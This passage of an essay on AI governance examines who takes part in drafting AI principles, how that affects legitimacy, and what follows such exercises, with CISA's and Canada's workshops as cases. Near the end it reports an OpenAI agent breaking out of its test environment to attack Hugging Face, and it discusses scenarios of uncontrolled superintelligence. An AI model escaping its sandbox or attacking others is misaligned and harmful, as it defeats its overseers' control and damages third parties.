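FLI had once worked closely with the industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, drew more than 100 leading figures in technology and produced 23 principles for AI, which Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's futures programme, told Nguyen that excluding companies this time was "a very deliberate design choice". In her experience, corporate interests eventually dominated discussions of AI's effects on society because of the companies' size and money. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said that former colleagues now ran large companies that were racing one another and put shareholders before safety.

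The exclusion applied mainly to large developers. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a page made for the event, lists the heads of two small AI firms. Of the 100 people listed, 12 worked for the institute and six for a studio that seems to have helped run the meeting. Almost all the rest came from American organisations, so the group was geographically narrow despite its political breadth.

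FLI also kept control of the agenda and much of the text. Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre opened the meeting by describing a "race to replace" human beings and asked participants to produce a declaration that offered an alternative. That would have been a difficult starting point for someone who thought AI companies were mostly doing a good job. Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants had worked on the principles at several earlier workshops, and that the group in New Orleans met to ratify them. FLI wrote the preamble, and the published declaration uses the same words as the version on the event page.

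The resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March, contains 33 principles. They include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. At least 94 per cent of attendees approved each principle, a remarkable level of agreement for a group that included supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. But most of the duties fall on companies that did not attend, and nobody present had to explain how an off-switch for a powerful model would work or what it would cost.

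The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, participated in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and endorsed the spirit of its principles, but published a supplement with it. The supplement calls for stronger collective bargaining, which none of the 33 principles mentions, and for workers to have a say in AI research and development. If the institute had written the declaration, collective bargaining would probably have been in the main text, though the institute may simply have wanted to promote its existing policies.

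The power to leave was spread more evenly than in Brussels. The declaration would impress politicians only if it united groups that normally oppose one another. Randi Weingarten, the president of a large teachers' union, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but an alliance with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents would make them nervous. If the conservatives or the unions had left, FLI would have lost much of what made the document unusual. Weingarten could not attend, but she helped draft the declaration, so she may have had more influence on the text than some of those who did attend.

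FLI also commissioned a poll, in which support for the declaration's principles ranged from 69 to 80 per cent, according to Nguyen. Javorsky said that civil society groups gathered in a room could wrongly believe they were representative and needed to check with the public. The poll provided some of that check, though respondents could only react to ideas others had chosen. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration.

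### A seat for every country at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and opened it to all 193 member states. ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026) says it was meant to make governance reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced". Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 member states sent no delegation.

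CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. Other totals range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,000, from a speaker at the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A meeting this large leaves little time for anyone to speak. Twelve hours of debate, divided equally among the 163 delegations and 1,000 organisations, would have given each about 37 seconds.

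People could also take part through written consultations. Over six months the organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). The two continents have about three-quarters of the world's population and include rich countries such as Japan, so the poorest countries may still have been underrepresented. Even so, the group was much broader than the one at Bletchley.

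States had the most control over the agenda. The organisers based the four themes on clauses of the resolution governments had adopted, though outside groups could suggest how to structure the event and apply to help lead a session. Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of Partnership on AI, led the safety session with Costa Rica's technology minister. Two diplomats, from El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for the official summary.

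Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the assumption that wider access to AI is always desirable. A convenor who treats a government delegation as speaking for a poorer country could therefore miss opposition from people who live there. Aneja and Gupta also think that senior officials largely set the terms of the Dialogue, and they want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to change its priorities.

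The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent, but Tanner and colleagues write that it took part at working level. The UN's scientific panel had just reported that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Losing El Salvador, a co-chair, would not have reduced the Dialogue's influence over frontier AI, but any agreement on frontier models is much less useful when the United States takes little interest.

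Three weeks earlier, the G7 heads of government had discussed regulation over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described this as a table for heads of state and technology executives, "with the rest of the world looking on". Small meetings make real conversation easier, and the executives could probably say more to the French president in an hour than most organisations could say to anyone during two days in Geneva.

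### Why participation is uneven

Organisers tend to invite people they know or have heard of. Tegmark's contacts shaped the group in New Orleans, the Dumfries House talks drew people from companies, government and academia, and Partnership on AI brought mainly unions and civil society groups to Washington. An open call like the AI Office's reduces this problem, but people still have to hear about the process and believe it is worth their time.

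Small organisations have little staff time to spare. If reading a draft of the EU code, attending a meeting and writing comments took four days per working group in each round, following all four groups through three rounds would have taken 48 working days, or more than two months of one person's work. A large company could assign a different lawyer to each group and ask its engineers for help, but a charity with three employees would have had to choose one subject or neglect its other work.

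Travel adds to the cost, especially for people from poorer countries. The UN held the first session of its AI dialogue in Geneva and will hold the next in New York, two of the world's most expensive cities. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Finlay and Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora ask for a trust fund like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money can attend. A fund could pay for flights and hotels, but a small group may also need someone to cover the attendee's work while they are away.

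Language can exclude people who can afford to attend. After the Geneva session, participants in a Global Network Initiative meeting called for fairer treatment of different languages and more funding for poorer countries. Interpreters help during a plenary, but drafting depends on small differences between words. A campaigner who reads English as a third language may notice too late that a duty to "prevent" harm has become a duty to "address" it.

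Technical knowledge matters most when the subject is narrow. In January 2025 only 9 per cent of members of the committee writing European AI standards came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Few charities employ people who can argue about how to test a model. But convenors can overestimate how much expertise a question requires. A benefits adviser who has seen a system fail may stay silent in a discussion full of unfamiliar terms.

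Secrecy makes these differences worse. People cannot ask to attend a meeting they do not know about, and those left out of the New Orleans meeting had no chance to comment before FLI released the declaration. FLI may have needed that secrecy, since some guests could have faced pressure from their own side for meeting with political enemies. That reason is weaker for a public body drafting rules. If the Commission did show the latest text to a few companies first, it could have sent the same file to everyone at the same time without endangering anybody.

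Developers also have an advantage that travel funding and better translation would not remove. A convenor who wants a voluntary agreement on frontier AI needs the companies that build it, and the companies know this. The experts drafting the EU code could have finished it even if a consumer group had left in protest, though the Commission might have been embarrassed. But if every large provider had refused to sign, almost nobody would have followed the code. The Commission therefore had a reason to take the providers' objections more seriously, even if nobody intended to favour them.

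A company's power to refuse depends on the consequences of refusing. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and has given up a simpler way of showing that it does. A company that declines to join a workshop or endorse a set of principles faces no similar consequence. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by not asking the labs for anything, but its declaration will bind them only if legislators turn its principles into law.

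## How uneven participation affects legitimacy

A legislator asked to turn the Pro-Human AI Declaration into law might reasonably wonder why people who never saw a draft should accept it. The same doubt applies to the Dumfries House Principles, whose drafters worked in confidence. Legitimacy is a process's claim to acceptance by the people it affects, and political scientists often judge it by three tests.

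### Three tests of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf set out two of the tests in his work on the European Union, including *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected had a say, and output legitimacy on whether the results solve their problems. In a 2013 article, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between. It depends on whether the people running it are competent, open and accountable, and deal fairly with everyone who wants to contribute.

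An exercise can do well on one kind of legitimacy and badly on another. If four biosecurity specialists spend an afternoon designing an excellent test of whether an AI model can help someone make a virus, the output is good, but almost nobody has had a say in it. Every member state could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, but the United States took little interest, so it is hard to see how the Dialogue will change any frontier model. The EU's code of practice did well on input and may do well on output, since most large providers agreed to follow it. A few companies allegedly saw the latest text in private, which would be a problem of throughput.

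Schmidt argues that the tests are not interchangeable. Good results can sometimes make up for limited participation, but a fair procedure cannot make up for a policy that doesn't work. A biased or secretive procedure can also discredit an effective policy. If the allegation about the EU code is true, a consumer group has reason to distrust a clause whose wording it would otherwise have supported.

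### The case for small groups of experts

A small meeting may produce franker discussion, and the US Federal Reserve provides some evidence. In 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared.

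Publicity therefore seems to make people less candid. But the Fed changed what it published, not who sat on the committee, so the evidence supports keeping discussions confidential rather than excluding unions. Union officials can keep a secret as well as professors can, and lab employees probably have more to fear from the rival labs taking part than from the charities.

Small groups should also be faster, but preparation and the purpose of the text seem to matter at least as much as the number of people. The Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles 78 days after the meeting in Scotland, whereas the EU code took about nine months from its opening session. However, the code is much more detailed, and companies use it to show that they comply with a law. The New Orleans meeting had roughly 90 people, and its principles came out faster than either text, five weeks after the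 meeting ended, but participants had already worked on them at earlier workshops.

A better argument for limiting participation, at least for voluntary measures, is that they need developers' cooperation. A convenor may worry that a lab will stay away if it expects to face thirty hostile campaigners. Yet most large providers signed the EU code after a crowded consultation, whereas no company formally signed the Dumfries House Principles, which several had helped to draft in private. The most likely explanation is that refusing the code puts a company at a disadvantage under the AI Act.

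### Agenda control and decoration

The strongest objection to small groups is that their members decide what everyone else will discuss. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the table at the 2023 Bletchley summit, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Kak praised the commitments to test models before release, but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Testing is a good idea, but a large lab can afford it more easily than a small competitor can. A group that includes only large labs and governments is unlikely to spend much time discussing that disadvantage.

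Including more people does not solve the problem if they cannot change anything. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of the work is invisible, such as solving online puzzles that label images to improve AI systems, usually without pay. In consultation, people give their views at particular moments. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which participants share power. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation cites people's involvement as evidence that its system is fair, even though they had little influence over it.

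A workshop, like an AI design project, can include participants only for appearance. If a convenor names a union in a report but changes nothing in response to its comments, the convenor benefits from the union's reputation and gives it nothing in return. The union might have done better to stay away and criticise the report from outside.

A convenor can reject a participant's proposal without having included that participant only for show. If critics treated every rejected proposal as proof of tokenism, a convenor could only clear itself by giving everyone what they wanted. Under a fairer test, the convenor would name some passages that outside participants changed and explain why it rejected their most important requests.

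### More influence requires more inclusion

How much participation an exercise needs depends on what people will do with its results. If twelve students play Intelligence Rising only as a teaching exercise, a fisherman in Senegal has no serious complaint about being left out. He would have a stronger complaint if his government planned its economy using a set of scenarios written in London. People affected by a text that guides the enforcement of a law have an even stronger claim to take part, because companies and regulators may rely on that text for years.

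A useful measure of how much uneven participation affects legitimacy is how hard it would be for people who were absent to reverse the result. They can ignore a foresight game or argue with a report, but reversing a technical standard might take years, by which time companies would have built their products around it. Informal influence also matters, because a private lunch between executives and heads of government produces no binding text but may settle which proposals officials work on next.

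The dispute over how the US government examines frontier models shows how this demand arises. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy, and that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to govern AI "where it can be seen and questioned". A small lab has more reason to care about rules that could delay its next product than about who attended a private discussion of AI in general, especially if its largest competitors have already read the rules.

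The government may have good reason to hide some of its tests, since a developer that knows the exact questions could train a model to pass them. That would justify withholding the questions, but not withholding the rules on who must take the test and what happens to those who fail.

Convenors cannot always predict how influential an exercise will become. A ministry could use the notes from a training game to draft a regulation two years later. The ministry should then consult the people the regulation would affect, even if the original players had no reason to.

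### Evidence that the mix of participants changes results

Researchers have studied this question less than convenors' confident recommendations of diversity suggest. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed European projects that used scenarios for policymaking. Many researchers argue that involving stakeholders is crucial if scenarios are to affect decisions, but Andersen and colleagues point out that few studies examine why, how and to what ends it matters. Sustainability research has a similar gap. Musch and von Streit (2020), in *(Un)intended effects of participation in sustainability science*, report that empirical work linking the way participation is run to its effects is rare.

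There is better evidence that specialists and other people start with different expectations. Tichy (2004), in *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and forecasting*, analysed an Austrian Delphi survey and found that respondents who rated their own expertise most highly were also the most optimistic about the technologies. Tichy thought this was because they were personally involved in the field and underestimated how hard it would be to turn an invention into something people used. To correct for this, Tichy favoured a panel with different levels of expertise.

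*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner et al., 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, who rated 71 brief scenarios about AI's effects. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In their overall judgements, the experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much. A panel of experts would therefore tend to approve some systems that a public panel would reject, even if both agreed on how risky the systems were.

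The gap is also wide in the United States. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Sixty-four per cent of the public and 39 per cent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Yet majorities of both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little, so participants in a mixed workshop might agree more easily on policy than on what to expect from AI.

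These surveys do not show who is right. Bold guesses about the speed of AI progress have recently been fairly accurate, including the pace built into Intelligence Rising. Experts' optimism is more worrying when they judge what happens after a system is deployed somewhere they have never worked, such as a school or a benefits office. The stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected about AI in the news suggest that other groups can add something to these judgments.

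An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came closer to showing how the makeup of a group changes the text it produces. In 2023 they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The participants mostly voted on short statements and did not have to negotiate with Anthropic, so the experiment is better evidence of how the two groups' starting points differ than of what happens when the groups meet.

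### Whether the public accepts the result

Legitimacy also depends on people who will never attend a workshop. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested how 3,102 Belgians reacted to decisions involving a minipublic, a small group of ordinary citizens who meet to discuss a policy. Political support was higher than for a decision made by elected representatives alone if the government fully adopted the citizens' recommendations, and lower if it did not adopt them. Holding a citizens' panel without knowing whether anyone will use its recommendations may therefore do more harm than not holding one.

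*(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2023) used survey experiments that varied which organised groups took part in policymaking. Respondents considered policymaking more legitimate when the groups were balanced than when business dominated.

A study from another field should make convenors uneasy about that finding. In *All Male Panels?*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2019) gave Americans a news story about a committee of eight legislators reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. The committee was either all men or half women, and it either strengthened or weakened the penalties. Readers saw a decision against women's interests as more legitimate when women made up half the committee, and the effect was especially strong among men.

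Balanced participation can make people more willing to accept a decision that harms the very group whose presence reassured them. Sloane and colleagues have a similar concern. If a workshop includes six trade unionists and six executives and then recommends weaker protection against dismissal by algorithm, newspaper readers may assume that the unions got a fair deal. They can judge this better if the convenor also publishes what the unions asked for.

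All three studies measured reactions to written descriptions, and none concerned frontier AI. People who read briefly about a panel may care less about who sits on it than people who lose their jobs because of its advice.

### Two texts, with and without developers

Different groups wrote the Dumfries House Principles and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, both from 2026. People from the main AI developers helped write the Principles in confidential talks, while the Declaration's organisers left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

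The ten Dumfries headings are broad, but each has a set of "practical implications". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays some of these from Politico. The Future of Life Institute's text has 33 short principles under five headings.

| Subject | Dumfries House Principles | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and extreme risk | Prudence at the frontier, and a duty on developers to address "potential existential risks" | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
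| AI that copies itself | A red line that needs international agreement | Nobody may design such a system |
| Harm caused by AI | Developers and deployers share a "proportionate responsibility" for foreseeable harms | Legal liability for defects and poor safety controls, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| Decisions about people's lives | Humans decide whether to kill, convict, or deny care or liberty, and people can appeal to a human | Humans choose whether to delegate decisions, with no list of reserved ones |
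| Children | Protection from manipulation | No exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI |
| Environment | AI should serve it, and data centres built without local support may not last | No mention |
| AI's own status | Left open | No legal personhood |

Despite their different origins, both texts call for humans to stay in charge, the benefits of AI to be shared, and power over it to be accountable. On the status of AI, the developers' opinions differ from their text. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the principles cannot resolve questions such as "AI's ultimate form". But according to Thesis9, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed them by arguing that AI should be a tool rather than a fully autonomous or conscious entity, a position many people in New Orleans would have supported.

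The largest difference is in what developers would have to do. Seven of the 33 Pro-Human principles directly mention companies, developers or executives. For example, they forbid companies to have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and they rule out government bailouts. Another principle would require chatbots to be tested before release for whether they increase suicidal thoughts. Among the reported Dumfries clauses, the nearest equivalent to the declaration's criminal penalties is that people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be "held to account", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, which doesn't specify who would do this or how. The declaration, in turn, requires almost nothing of churches, unions or campaign groups, the kinds of organisation that wrote it.

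Leaving developers out made the Pro-Human principles less technically sound. One requires that, if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. This is reasonable, but developers often could not comply because they do not fully understand their own models. Another forbids systems designed to "autonomously self-improve", but does not make clear whether an AI system that writes most of its successor's code would break the rule. A lab engineer would probably have raised both problems quickly, but might also have used them to argue for deleting the principles, which is presumably what the organisers feared.

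The Dumfries text has advantages over the declaration. It names decisions that humans must make, gives people a way to challenge a machine's involvement in them, and recognises that the most dangerous uses of AI need agreement between countries. The declaration does not mention international agreement, which is a serious omission if a developer could simply move abroad.

Some of these differences have causes other than whether developers took part. The king has cared about the environment for decades, and D'Cruz (2026), writing for his foundation in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, says the principles recognise "the wisdom of the natural world". The Future of Life Institute campaigned against extreme risks from AI long before it met in New Orleans. The two groups also wrote for different audiences, one international and the other mostly American politicians.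 Developers' influence is the most plausible explanation for the softer wording about liability, because liability would cost them money, but it is a poor explanation for the clause on data centres, which they had little reason to want.

Both texts have obvious gaps in input legitimacy. The Ditchley Foundation lists people from civil society and philanthropy among the guests at the launch, and D'Cruz confirms that civil society was represented at the September summit, but neither explains who could change the wording of the Dumfries text. The declaration drew on a much wider range of political opinion but on hardly anyone outside the United States. The Future of Life Institute did better on throughput legitimacy because it published how widely attendees supported the principles, whereas readers of the Dumfries text do not know whether any of its clauses was only narrowly accepted.

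### Remedies and their cost in candour

A convenor can draw participants by lot instead of relying on its contacts. Connected by Data, which coordinated the protest letter about Bletchley, also ran a People's Panel on AI, in which 11 randomly selected people followed public events around the summit and wrote recommendations. A group that small can miss minority views entirely. If one person in ten holds a view, a purely random group of 11 has about a 31 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. For a group of 60, the size of a citizens' panel on AI that Belgium held in 2024, the chance is about 0.2 per cent.

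Lab staff would probably say less in front of a panel of sixty strangers than in front of ten officials they know. A convenor can limit this loss by having the panel meet separately and giving it a reviewer's summary of the labs' private evidence. The panel would still have little bargaining power, since it has no cooperation to withdraw. But if van Dijk and Lefevere's result holds for AI, a government that ignores a panel loses public support, which gives it some reason to follow the panel's recommendations.

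Paying participants helps small organisations more than it changes what anyone says. By the previous section's estimate, following every part of the EU code might have taken a charity 48 working days. At £250 a day that would be £12,000, which is a lot for a charity with three employees but little for the European Commission. However, a group that hopes for another fee may soften its criticism, particularly if a developer is paying, so the convenor should fix the amount in advance and pay it regardless of what the group says.

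Separate meetings before a joint one can help people who would otherwise say little. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) placed people in 94 groups of five to decide how to redistribute income. When a group had few women and decided by majority vote, the women spoke much less than the men. The gap disappeared when such groups had to decide unanimously. Outnumbered union officials may also conclude that there is little point in talking if the majority can ignore them, though their position differs from that of the women in this experiment.

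A preliminary meeting gives such participants time to compare experiences, learn the vocabulary and choose the points that matter most. They may speak more frankly among themselves but less frankly in the joint session, because they have agreed on a position and don't want to break ranks. Requiring unanimity would make others listen to them, but would also let any single developer block a clause. Separate meetings can make inequality worse if only the strongest party gets one, as critics of the EU's workshops for model providers complained. Every group should be offered a separate meeting, and the convenor should publish a short note of what each one asked for.

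Publishing the list of participants inhibits candour less than publishing what they said, and it lets outsiders see if a meeting had twelve companies and no union. Some people might still stay away, especially if their supporters would object to the other participants. One compromise is to do what the organisers of the New Orleans meeting did, which was to keep the guest list secret beforehand and publish the names online later. Under the Chatham House Rule, the convenor would need participants' permission to do this, and should ask for it in the invitation.

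Recording dissent is the most informative remedy, but it would probably also discourage candour the most. Legislators would learn far more from reading that "four participants opposed this proposal because it would expose trade secrets" than from a claim of broad support. But if only three labs took part, readers could easily guess who had objected. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that some people would keep quiet as a result. Others might accept a vague clause rather than go on record against a clear one, which would make the final text less useful.

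Convenors can reduce that risk by recording the objection and the reasons for it without a name or sector, and letting dissenters identify themselves if they wish. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute did something similar with its supplement to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Ditchley Foundation could still publish which of the ten principles drew objections, and what the objectors wanted instead, without identifying them.

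## What happens after an exercise

A shared vision or a recorded objection changes nothing until someone with power acts on it. Convenors often say that an exercise "informed" policy, which could mean many things. *The impact of foresight on policy-making* (da Costa, Warnke and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes six functions that foresight can serve for policymakers, each of which would leave different evidence.

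### Six functions and how to recognise them

Foresight informs policy when officials use what they learn from it in a decision. It makes policy easier to carry out when the people responsible already understand the problem and know one another. It can bring the public into policymaking, turn a group's conclusions into specific policy options, or change how government is organised so that it copes better with long-term problems. Foresight can also be symbolic, giving the public the impression that policy rests on rational information, whether or not it does.

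| Function | What would show it in an exercise on frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Informing policy | Officials use a finding they did not have before in a document that leads to a decision |
| Easing execution | Companies and agencies put a rule into practice faster than in similar cases without an exercise |
| Bringing in the public | A policy changes after people outside government and industry object to a draft |
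| Defining policy | An option drafted in the exercise turns up in a bill or a budget |
| Changing how government works | A ministry sets up a permanent unit or procedure that outlasts the minister |
| Symbol only | A minister praises the exercise, but the decision was made earlier or never comes |

When an exercise aims at several of these functions, they can conflict, because officials who want information need to hear where the participants disagree, while those who want a rule to go smoothly would rather hear that everyone supports it.

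Havas and colleagues point out that effects on policy usually appear well after the exercise, because policymakers need time to absorb new ideas and then bargain over them. This delay makes the evidence harder to collect. In Britain, the environment ministry relied heavily on a foresight project about flooding for its long-term strategy, and the Treasury acknowledged the project's contribution to its 2004 spending review. Both ministries had money at stake, which makes this good evidence. Another British project, on online trust and crime, may have lost influence partly because the responsible minister changed.

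### An American exercise and its playbook

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which plans with companies and foreign governments, ran the exercise and later held another. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises went beyond conventional cyber incidents to explore how government and industry could share information, and the agency would put the lessons into a playbook.

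CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It asks companies that develop, supply or use AI systems to tell the agency about attacks and vulnerabilities, and includes checklists of what to report. The agency can then analyse the reports and warn others. Everything in the playbook is voluntary.

Few AI exercises have led so directly to something an official could use. But CISA had planned the playbook since the first exercise, so the exercises probably affected its contents more than whether it was written. A draft from before June 2024 would show how much the players changed the playbook.

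The unit behind the playbook soon lost most of its support staff. In July 2025 a contract with the technology firm ICF expired, and the number of ICF contractors working for the unit fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The unit had few federal employees, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and helped it deal with more than 100 other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but did not identify them. Companies could still report incidents using the checklist, but fewer people would be available to read the reports and warn other likely victims.

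In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported in November that CISA was not part of the new group advising the president on AI. Experts thought this could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators, whom CISA had spent years getting to know.

Sharing also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they exchange threat information with one another and with the government. The law lapsed in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, so a company lawyer asked that month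 whether to send CISA details of a breach could reasonably advise waiting a week. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that a defence bill passed by the House would renew the law until 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

Since July 2026 the government has been building another channel. Gold Eagle is a voluntary clearinghouse in which companies and agencies use frontier AI to find flaws in important software, check them and get them fixed, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes software that sorts the reports and removes duplicates, which CISA needs because AI now finds so many flaws. Gold Eagle was designed to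 handle software flaws, such as one in a bank's systems. The playbook is closer to what officials would need if an AI agent had left its test environment and was attacking another company. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, too, would be at risk if the 2015 law lapsed.

Companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that voluntary sharing was not working well. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment in the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed similar incidents, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The companies may have told CISA sooner in private. But in November the task force was still discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents,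 and ways to let infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. There would have been less need for these discussions if the 2025 arrangement had been enough.

Havas and colleagues found that networks formed in a foresight exercise seem to need funding after it ends. Procedures appear to need it too. A four-hour game cost CISA very little compared with the staff needed to answer the phone for years afterwards.

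### A government office as co-host in Ottawa

A convenor can try to shorten the time between an exercise and a decision by involving the people who prepare decisions. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part under the Chatham House Rule. Facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups.

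In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five futures for 2030 that the group considered. In one, AI stops improving. In another, it advances without matching people in every field, but society comes to depend on it dangerously. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Two or more rivals control it in the first of these, one actor controls it in the second, and nobody controls it in the third. The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the possibility that someone builds AI at or above human level within five years.

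Participants also proposed measures that few governments have been willing to adopt, including barring anyone from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. That is striking for a meeting that included industry, but the report lists recommendations that participants raised, whether or not everyone accepted them.

The report also proposes opposing measures for different scenarios. If AI progress stalls, it suggests encouraging businesses to adopt AI. If a system might escape control, it suggests that governments work together to stop anyone building it. A prime minister's adviser would need to know which measure to take first and what would justify a switch. Trigger points like those discussed at Partnership on AI's workshop could help.

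The Privy Council Office did not adopt the report. Participants could comment on a draft, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of everyone who attended or of their organisations. The report is dated 2026, so the public waited at least nine months for it, a long time given its warning that the most dangerous systems might be only a year or two away. The officials who attended did not have to wait, and they were the more important audience for this exercise.

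Outsiders will have difficulty seeing any follow-up. If an official quoted the workshop in advice to the cabinet, Canada's access-to-information law could keep that advice closed for 20 years. A convenor close to decision-makers may therefore have more influence than one that publishes for everybody, but less proof of it. The Privy Council Office could provide some proof without releasing cabinet papers if it stated which recommendations it had examined and which department was now responsible for each.

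A later change in Canadian policy would not by itself show that the workshop had an effect. Canada could decide to fund research on controlling AI because of the workshop, an incident abroad or a request from an ally. Interviews with the officials who drafted the decision would help, especially if the researchers mentioned the workshop only after asking what had changed the officials' minds.

### Fathom and independent verification

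Fathom, the convenor of the Ashby Workshops, came to them with its own policy of promoting independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would approve to check whether AI products are safe. In its 2026 report, Fathom recommends them as "a concrete framework to create trust without stifling innovation". It argues that other high-stakes industries already have ways to evaluate products, and that companies hold back from using AI when nobody has verified it.

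The best-known bill based on the idea is California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and would have given developers some protection in court if a certified model hurt someone. The bill did not pass that year. California instead adopted SB 53, which does not set up a market in private certifiers.

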